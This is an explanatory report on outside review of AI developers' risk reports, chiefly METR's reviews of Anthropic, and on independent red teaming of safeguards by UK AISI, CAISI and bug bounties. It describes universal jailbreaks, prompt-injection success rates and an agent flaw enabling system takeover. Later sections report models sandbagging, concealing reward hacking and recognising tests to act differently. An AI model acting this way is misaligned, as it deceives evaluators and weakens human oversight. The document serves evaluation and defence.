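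METR also said it was more confident in its agreement because people had used Opus 4.6 for weeks after its release without a major incident or a dramatic new demonstration of its abilities. This is real evidence, but a company can't have it when deciding whether to release a model. It is also weak evidence about sabotage that a model would attempt only in rare, high-stakes situations.

### May 2026: a sound conclusion with inadequate evidence

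METR's most critical review covered the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued in that section that there was very low catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR also used non-public material, including some that Anthropic had supplied for an earlier review.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the survey was poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this one. When Anthropic summarised the results, it also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

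METR also raised an objection that would have applied even to a perfect survey. Anthropic focused on whether a model could fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI could substantially speed up AI research before it could fully automate it. That speed-up could contribute to the same danger.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk is very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Citing METR's agreement without this context would therefore give a badly misleading impression of the report. A reviewer without independent test results might have had to reject Anthropic's conclusion or say that it could not reach a conclusion.

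METR again reviewed the original and an updated version. The updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, omits the complaint about the missing answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct the error. METR still judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic could correct the count by editing a sentence, but fixing the other problems would have required a better survey.

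### Reviewing the experiment before the report

An outsider who had seen the survey before Anthropic ran it could have suggested a larger sample and better questions. METR gave OpenAI this kind of advice on gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. METR published a summary on October 23, 2025, which its *Updates* describes as covering both its recommendations for OpenAI's Preparedness experiments and how OpenAI followed up.

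Reviewing the methodology before the experiments can improve the evidence, while a reviewer who arrives afterward can usually only point out flaws. The timing is especially important for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw them once people have copied them. Publishing the advice with the company's response also helps, since good recommendations have no effect if the company ignores them. Even a reviewer who approves an experiment's design still has to check whether the company ran it properly and reported the results accurately.

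### October 2026: reading the report alone

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, 2026. The 186-page report covers the company's models as of July 15. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that estimate with eight numbered claims. Anthropic argues, for instance, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that appears only in certain situations. Anthropic lists ways it could be wrong, including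 that a model's abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

This structure lets a reviewer accept one claim and dispute another. But the claims are still not easy to test, because many are no more specific than "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, complained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that companies do not make structured, standardised claims that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. Her complaint seems to apply even to this unusually detailed report, because it is hard to say what observation would show that a "somewhat unlikely" problem was really likely.

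METR's review of the misalignment section appeared on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarized METR as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

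Reviewers who see only the internal report can judge whether the eight claims fit together and whether the evidence in the text supports them, but they can do little to check whether that evidence is accurate or complete. The training-pressure correction in 2025 came from a checklist and a follow-up question, and this review had neither. METR's agreement in October 2026 therefore gives less assurance than its similarly worded agreement a year earlier.

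### November 2026: "not yet by a factor of 2"

METR had much better access for its review of the automated research section, which it carried out alongside a larger study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

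The public and private versions of the report gave different impressions of how close the models were to a twofold speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

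The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false. But Anthropic left out the uncertainty, which in any such measurement is much larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2. A reader would reasonably have concluded that the factor was safely below two.

METR could see this because Anthropic had given it internal information. According to METR's account, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this included benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic researchers who specialised in the question met METR frequently and spent substantial time collecting data. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive.

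METR's larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), went beyond the models in the risk report. Its main benchmark analysis found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

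Overall, most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR attributed most of the increase to AI, but Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much AI had contributed. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly treated this as very loose evidence, since researchers who write code faster may still have to wait for a training run.

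The review came out 113 days after the July 15 cut-off. By then METR had published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The finding about the early warning threshold was therefore a judgement about what Anthropic should have concluded in the summer, and came too late to affect decisions about the models it covered.

### The chapter METR did not review

Neither of METR's reviews of the August report covered biological weapons, an area where Anthropic disclosed a serious lapse. Anthropic uses classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build such weapons. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on contractors' 133 million conversations with the models.

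METR published two reviews during those eleven months, but both concerned sabotage by the models, and the 2025 report expressly excluded help with biological weapons, so METR had no particular reason to find the gap. But someone who had read only that an outside reviewer agreed with Anthropic about catastrophic risk could easily have assumed the review was broader than it was.

According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous report and in October 2026 was reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August report.

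### How reviewers judge redactions

For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on what it planned to remove from the report. METR considered four things:

- the general nature and extent of the redactions
- whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency
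- whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

The redactions were small and covered technical details of how Anthropic filtered data and trained its models, how its models differed from one another, and the status of some internal research. Anthropic said the details could help people misuse the models or help competitors, and METR found both reasons justified. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction in the text, which gave readers some assurance that the company had not removed anything else without disclosing it.

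The one improvement METR asked for was that Anthropic at least summarise what it was withholding about effective compute, because the estimate was important to the argument about Opus 4's abilities. In the final report, Anthropic said it had given METR such an estimate but did not publish the figure. Readers could then see that part of METR's agreement rested on an estimate they could not check.

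For the November 2026 assessment, METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing the confidential information.

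Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would give others a roadmap and so worsen the risks that worried METR.

Anthropic's argument for the redactions is strong, but it is also convenient for a company with commercial secrets to protect. Outsiders can't judge how much of the missing material would have been dangerous to publish, because they can't see it. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it and, as Brinsa reports, said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them acceptable if the alternative was no report,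 and suggested that Congress ask to see the full version.

METR now opens its assessments with a redaction summary, where it can disclose whether the company removed anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is METR's study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states in the summary that no company had redacted anything important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The report also discusses how METR's relationships with the companies affected redactions and unflattering claims. A redaction summary would not reveal that kind of influence, because a company has no need to redact a sentence that the reviewer has already softened.

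### What a right to check the text changes

Anthropic had some control over the text of METR's reviews before publication, but its rights varied considerably.

| Review | Anthropic's rights before publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Checking the text under a nondisclosure agreement | Anthropic made no changes |
| October 20, 2026, misalignment | Vetoing the review or redacting any part of it | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor edits after its feedback |
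| November 5, 2026, acceleration assessment | Redacting any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In 2025, METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information but would not try to approve the conclusions. METR says it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone as a result. Jurkovic and colleagues also say they kept all of their conclusions in October 2026, and in November METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. None of these cases shows any sign that Anthropic used its rights to turn an unfavourable verdict into a favourable one.

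METR's rights affected how far others could test its verdict. Other researchers can go through the 2025 review argument by argument and disagree with it, but for much of the November assessment they can only decide how far to trust METR.

Reviewers who know that a company can veto their review may also write more cautiously, even if the company never uses the veto. If Anthropic had blocked a review, the public might never have learned that it existed, so the published reviews could be the more favourable ones. The October 2026 veto is surprising because Anthropic's framework promises reviewers freedom to publish, but METR's reviewers had started work before Anthropic announced new terms.

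Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced those terms on October 15. They give a METR team access similar to an employee's. NDTV reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings about risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question them publicly without revealing what they cover. That would make an unjustified redaction more embarrassing, but readers still would not see the redacted evidence. SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

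### Errors, omissions and facts taken on trust

Most of the problems that METR described in detail are errors of reasoning. Of the twelve issues left in the 2025 review, two concern missing information and ten concern the strength of an argument. For example, Anthropic treated the fact that Opus 4 was easy to trick into breaking its rules as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR replied that how easily a model can be tricked has little to do with whether it can carry out such plans.

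A subtler case involved reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing the task properly. Anthropic had penalised the cheating it caught. It observed that cheating in the model's code and mentions of cheating in its reasoning had fallen at the same rate, and argued that the mentions would have fallen faster if the model were learning to hide its cheating. METR did not think it was obvious that they would. Anyone with the relevant expertise could have raised either objection from the public report, so reviewers can sometimes be useful without privileged access.

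Reporting errors are different because the argument can still look sound. The missing survey answer is the clearest example. The August sentence about a factor of two is a borderline case, since Anthropic gave its best estimate but left out its doubts. A reviewer usually needs the underlying data, or at least the private version of the report, to find reporting errors, but they are the easiest to correct once found.

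Reviewers find omissions by asking about things the company has not mentioned or has not examined closely. The pressure on Opus 4's reasoning is the best example. One round of questions may not be enough. In the November assessment, METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. METR was therefore not confident in its final answer and might have published a different one if it had stopped earlier.

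METR had to take the remaining facts largely on trust. In 2025 these included the compute estimate, most of the checklist answers, and Anthropic's statement that no employee had reported a sabotage-related breach of its framework. In 2026 they included the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR did not ask to try those models itself, so a mistake in the scores could have distorted its estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing.

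## How independent red teaming works and what its results show

Red teamers can check a developer's claim that a safeguard works by trying to get past it. In most published exercises, they look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to give help that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests, so it is especially useful to an attacker who needs help with a long series of steps.

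### One exercise, from threat to publication

Between May and August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a browser and other tools on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the exercise in unusual detail.

The testers looked for universal jailbreaks that would produce help with biological misuse, as OpenAI's policies define it. Results for one threat may not hold for others, because a developer may defend one area much better than another. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI describes a model that took the institute about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. A system card that covered only the biological test would have made that model look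 much safer than it was.

OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal guidance on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning OpenAI's monitoring models produced when evaluating a conversation. OpenAI switched off account bans, and sometimes individual safeguards, so that the testers could examine one component at a time.

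Readers need to know which configuration was tested to interpret the result. A jailbreak that works with a monitor switched off shows a weakness in the remaining layers, but the complete product might still block it. The developer builds the test version, so it can distort the result, deliberately or by accident, by supplying one that differs from the version it releases.

The institute's team included experts in both red teaming and biosecurity. An exercise like this needs both, because someone who gets an answer past a filter may not know whether it would help anyone build a weapon. The two organisations met about once a week, and testing continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

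NPR reports that evaluators often have only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but had only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

UK AISI's team attacked both individual model responses and the whole product, by hand and with automated tools. Testing the whole product was especially useful because it revealed mistakes in its settings that let harmful content through without triggering moderation. Nobody would have found these mistakes by testing the model alone.

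OpenAI's policies determined which answers counted as failures in this exercise, but companies have different rules. Anthropic expected the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, to block even penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission. An answer that counts as a failure under that rule could be acceptable for a product that serves only verified security staff.

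Test results can also be disputed. Eduard Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic rejected a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was grading a test of its own safeguard. Testers can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on the criteria in advance and grading the answers themselves.

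UK AISI privately sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering changes, to some with changes to policy enforcement, and to others with further classifier training. It also kept a set of the institute's universal jailbreaks to test later versions of its monitors. The testers then attacked the repaired system, repeating the process.

Retesting matters because a repair may block the reported attack but miss close variations on it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a universal jailbreak that government testers found in the company's classifiers. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness instead of patching that one attack. If a developer releases a model before the retest, outsiders will not have checked whether the repair works.

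UK AISI judged that OpenAI's full moderation system became substantially stronger over the three months. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. A real attacker who triggered that many would probably have lost their account before finishing.

OpenAI published its account on September 12 without reporting how many hours the institute worked, how many attempts it made, or its success rate. These numbers would help attackers little but would let readers judge how hard the testers had tried.

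Some outside testers also need permission to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company reviews and approves publications by its third-party assessors to protect confidential information and check the facts. Its sample contract treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on the results, which removes one reason for testers to be lenient. But its right of approval, like Anthropic's over some of METR's reviews, gives it some control over what the public learns.

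### What one success proves

If a developer claims that a safeguard reliably blocks a certain kind of help, one reproducible jailbreak refutes the claim, even if a thousand earlier attempts failed. Testers have to reproduce the jailbreak because a model's answers vary and a single strange output could be a fluke. It doesn't have to work every time, because an attacker can retry an attack that works half the time.

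Developers often claim only that jailbreaks are hard to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and that the company aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. A single jailbreak does not refute that claim, so the important result is how long the testers needed. Ten minutes would be a very bad result, while several weeks of expert work might be a good one.

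UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, argues that strong safeguards on the best models can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare. The delay is limited because the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling, and some developers will protect their models poorly.

A successful jailbreak does not show how much harm would follow. UK AISI warns that its measure of whether a model complied does not show whether the answer was accurate or usable by a novice. The best exercises test for these separately. The institute found that models under its universal jailbreaks gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards, so the attacks had not made the models much less useful.

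### What a failed search proves

The arithmetic for sampling records in a compliance review also works for attempted attacks. If testers make 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds, they can put a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the success rate per attempt. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three because the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts when none succeeds.

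At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker making 10,000 attempts would succeed about 30 times. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 attempts without a success are not enough to show it. To bring the upper bound on the rate down to one in a million, the testers would need about three million attempts without a success.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts do not affect one another. Real attackers learn from each refusal and reuse any approach that works, so their success rate can jump from almost zero to very high. The bound does not hold against them. Testing a thousand versions of one bad idea may also reveal less about a safeguard than testing ten different ideas.

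CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested ChatGPT Agent in 2025. According to OpenAI, the CAISI team found two security flaws but at first thought that attackers could not use them because other protections stood in the way. After more analysis, the team built an attack that succeeded about half the time. If it had stopped earlier, it would probably have reported that the flaws were harmless.

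The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists treating "absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the reasoning errors that outside reviewers find in developers' safety arguments. Failing to find a jailbreak can still be good evidence that a safeguard is strong if the testers would probably have broken a weak one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a serious jailbreak exists. If the testers fail to find it, that probability falls to about 9% if they would have found it nine times out of ten, but only to about 44% if they would have found it one time in five.

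How much we can learn from a failed attack depends heavily on the red team's record. By December 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. A failure by UK AISI would therefore be much more informative than one by a team that had never broken a strong safeguard.

Two teams can also reach very different results on the same product. VentureBeat reports that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent and found only three partial vulnerabilities. UK AISI, with months of work and deep access, found universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems that protected ChatGPT Agent. FAR.AI did warn that the product depended heavily on monitoring, which could become a single point of failure, and this warning proved more useful than its count of successful attacks.

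### Results from 2025 and 2026

UK AISI's best evidence of progress comes from two leading systems released six months apart. Its testers found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. Jailbreaking the earlier system took one expert 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public, while the later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

This is a large improvement, but it was found in only two systems, in one of the best-defended areas. UK AISI found much less progress in other areas, and simple, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Safeguards on open-weight models remained especially weak, because anyone with the weights can undo the model's refusal training and run it without a separate monitor.

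More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. UK AISI ran a public competition with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, and used the data to compare models' resistance to attacks with their scores on a standard science test. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes most of the differences to how much work developers put into their defences.

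The table compares four other exercises. The figures come from OpenAI's account of CAISI's work, OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and an SC Media report on Claude Fable 5. The Fable exercise was a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws.

| Testers and target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, ChatGPT Agent's security, 2025 | An expert team with early access to the product | Two flaws, and an attack that worked about half the time |
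| UK AISI, GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, 2026 | Six hours of expert work | A universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied |
| Public bug bounty, Claude Fable 5, 2026 | About 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, and two that worked only on particular tasks |
| Four private firms, GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, 2026 | Manual and automated attacks, with some information from inside the safeguards | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria |

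CAISI found flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but its account does not mention a retest.

OpenAI's fixes to GPT-5.5 are harder to assess. After UK AISI found a jailbreak, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final version because the one it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from separate outside campaigns. This is useful evidence that the safeguards block known attacks, but it does not show that an expert would have needed more than six hours to find a new one.

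OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in its next model, GPT-5.6. UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of the model's system card. OpenAI fixed the attacks that UK AISI had reported, but the institute expected further red teaming to find similar ones. The fixes had apparently blocked particular attacks without removing the weakness that made them possible.

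Four private firms failed to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra, which looks like real progress given that record. The firms had tested OpenAI's models before, and they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI also ran a fixed set of attacks on Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards outside the models. Astra resisted 91.5% of the cyber attacks, compared with 59.0% for Sol. For severe biological requests, the rates were 98.2% for Astra and 10.3% for Sol. This comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI had chosen attacks designed to beat its earlier models.

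The firms' result also depends on OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI first measured how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocked, then how much it damaged the model's abilities. This seems sensible, since an attack that leaves the model unable to do the task is not very dangerous. But an attack could partly succeed and still fall below the severity threshold, so the result does not mean that every attempt failed.

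OpenAI's own automated searches, which could use Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. The company added protections against them. Readers who saw only the outside firms' result might have concluded that there were no new jailbreaks to find.

The number of attempts to jailbreak Fable 5 overstates how thoroughly it was tested. The rule of three would give an upper bound of about 3 in 100,000 on the chance that an attempt produces a universal jailbreak, but it assumes independent attempts of equal quality, which bounty hunters do not make. The 100,000 attempts took 1,000 hours, an average of 36 seconds each, so many were probably small variations or automated. The 1,000 hours are better evidence, especially if skilled people contributed many of those hours. A separate private bounty produced 2,000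 submissions and no jailbreaks.

Red teamers can also reuse attacks from public competitions to test later models. Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks from competitions earlier in 2026. These were prompt injections, malicious instructions placed in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

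An attacker who can make more attempts is much more likely to succeed. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, an 8.5% success rate over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt, and an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed about 45% of the time. This is only a rough estimate because real scenarios vary. The competitors had also presumably written their attacks without access to Astra, and someone who studied it might do better.

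### Weak elicitation and the wrong configuration

UK AISI measured how much weak elicitation can lower a model's score in cybersecurity tests. Its staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions for one model, and the model's score rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the better setup, the model could reach a given level of performance while processing about 13% as much text.

UK AISI met a similar limit when it tested GPT-5.5. The model's results were still improving when it reached the institute's caps of 50 million tokens (fragments of text) for each short cyber task and 100 million for each simulated network attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. It might have done better with more tokens, so a developer should not treat that result as the model's upper limit.

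Refusals can also hide a model's abilities. SecureBio had trouble interpreting one of its biological tests of GPT-5.5 because the model refused so often. A high refusal rate suggests that a safeguard is working, but it is little evidence of what the model could do for someone who got past it. CAISI dealt with this in its cyber tests by switching to a version that refused less whenever the release version would not answer.

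Testers may also evaluate a version of the model that the developer doesn't release. SecureBio tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the one OpenAI released, and planned to repeat its evaluations on the released model. The differences may not have affected the results, but SecureBio could only confirm that by repeating the evaluations.

SC Media reports that in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5, an outside firm, 10a Labs, spent 20 hours trying and failing to create ransomware. The firm was attacking an older model, Opus 4.8, fitted with Fable's safeguards. The result is evidence about those safeguards, but Fable 5 might respond differently to the same attack. UK AISI points out that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if its monitor has not improved as well. For example, the model might understand a language that the monitor does not.

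### Models that recognise a test

One of METR's main objections to Anthropic's alignment evidence was based on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. This ability matters most when outsiders want to know how a model behaves of its own accord, for instance whether it deceives users or hides its abilities. It could also distort a test of safeguards if the model refuses more readily when it suspects a test.

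Apollo Research found signs of awareness of being tested in 22.1% of its samples from GPT-5.5, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. Forkast reports 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The Astra figure may not be directly comparable, because models that reason for longer have more opportunity to mention a test.

The GPT-5.5 results show why this is a problem. Apollo tested whether the model would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when it had a reason to. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag on any test in one group. But in another sandbagging test, the model showed awareness that it was being evaluated in 52% of the samples where it had a reason to underperform, and in none of the samples where it had no such reason. In some samples, it identified the evaluation as a test of sandbagging or deception.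 GPT-5.5 may have had no tendency to sandbag, or it may have recognised what the testers wanted.

More realistic tests only partly prevent models from suspecting that they are being evaluated. OpenAI had its newer models repeat real coding tasks from inside the company. One of them, Astra, mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 8.83% of the tasks, compared with 0.75% for the models that had originally done the work.

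GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, received 36% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also repeated the comparison using only tasks in which none of the compared models had mentioned an evaluation, and the reduction was about 37%. This suggests that awareness of being evaluated did not produce the improvement. However, OpenAI could exclude only tasks in which a model had expressed that awareness in writing, so METR's concern about unwritten awareness remains.

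UK AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The monitor found no case in which a model wrote that it intended to underperform, but in a few cases a model detected that it was being evaluated and behaved differently.

Experts disagree about how much these tests can still establish. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, believes developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models think nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, agrees that test results are hard to generalise to other settings, but he sees fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. His conclusion could hold even if models often recognise tests, but it becomes harder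 to defend as they get better at doing so.

### Testers and real attackers

Government testers usually have advantages that criminals lack. In the biological exercise with OpenAI, UK AISI could read the monitor's reasoning and keep attacking after triggering flags that would normally lead to a ban. OpenAI says these advantages helped the institute find failures that a malicious user would be much less likely to encounter. UK AISI also expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop the seven-hour jailbreak.

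The time experts need to break a safeguard is therefore more relevant to skilled attackers, and a short time doesn't predict how soon an ordinary user will succeed. But if somebody publishes the jailbreak, a novice only has to copy it, at least until the developer notices and fixes the weakness.

Real attackers can keep trying for months after a release, choose whichever kind of misuse the developer defends worst, and share what they learn. Testers with four days and a fixed list of forbidden requests cannot do all of that. How much protection account bans give depends on whether the company can keep a determined person from coming back.

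Bug bounties bring in a larger and more varied group of testers. Anthropic finds that they produce many different reports, while specialist teams are better at uncovering complex weaknesses. But a person who intends to use a jailbreak has little reason to report it for a reward, so somebody may have found one even if a bounty receives no successful submissions.

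## What document review and red teaming each miss

A company can do well in a document review and badly in red teaming, or the reverse, because the two checks use different evidence to answer different questions.

| | Document review | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do the company's records and arguments support its claims? | Can a determined person make the model or safeguard fail? |
| Who chooses the method | The reviewer chooses the questions, but the company designed the tests and wrote the records | The testers, within the time and access the company allows |
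| Evidence | Reports, minutes, test results, staff answers | Attacks on one version of the system |
| What a clean result means | The reviewer found no serious flaw in the material they saw | These testers did not break this version in the time they had |
| Typical error | Trusting a tidy record, or missing something nobody recorded | Treating a failed search as proof of safety, or testing the wrong configuration |

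Suppose a company's rules require a board committee to see the red team's results before a release. The red team knows what it found and when it sent its report, but it can't learn by attacking the model whether the committee received the report or met before the release. A reviewer with the minutes, emails and release date could determine both.

A reviewer might read that a filter blocked all 1,000 dangerous requests in the company's own test. That can be true even if the filter is weak, because the staff who wrote the requests may not have tried hard to beat it. Documents also tend to describe the system a company meant to build. In 2025, UK AISI found mistakes in the settings of OpenAI's product by attacking it, and a reviewer who read only a description of the intended settings would have missed them.

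Both kinds of error usually make a company look safer than it is. A trusting reviewer and a weak red team will each report no problems, and their agreement is much less reassuring if neither examined the same part of the company.

### Confirming an assessment or testing the claim another way

The Frontier Model Forum makes a related distinction between two functions of outside assessment, confirmation and robustness assessment. Most document review is confirmation, in which outsiders examine how a developer carried out its own assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Red teaming is a robustness assessment, in which outsiders test the developer's safety claims with different methods, usually ones they choose themselves.

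Suppose a developer reports that its model falls just short of a threshold for biological weapons. Outsiders could rerun the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring. They could also ask whether the tests measure the ability to build a weapon or just general knowledge of microbiology, and whether the scores justify the decision to release. Rerunning the tests might expose a scoring bug that nobody would notice by reading the test design. But if the tests measure the wrong ability, rerunning them will produce the same misleading result.

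Outside testers who use their own methods might find a danger that the developer never thought to test for. But their results are harder to compare with the developer's, because the field has no technical standards for such tests. If outside testers place the model above the threshold and the developer places it below, the developer may have tested it badly, or the outside testers' tasks may have been too easy. To find out which, someone has to examine the developer's methods.

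The Forum also describes supplementation, in which outside specialists help a developer with its own assessment, for example by designing a biology test. This can make the assessment much better, but it is not an independent check. A system card that mentions "outside experts" may be describing either supplementation or an independent check.

The Forum suggests that confirming selected points may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, and that robustness testing can be added as the model gets closer. This would save scarce expertise, but the developer's own tests determine how far away the model appears to be. Weak elicitation could therefore both understate the danger and lead to a lighter outside check. The Forum's report also doesn't cover regulatory compliance or broader auditing, so it offers little help with questions like whether a board received a warning.

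### Two evaluations that used both kinds of evidence

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, using its own tests and information from the company. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw reasoning, and updated its answers to key claims from a METR risk questionnaire.

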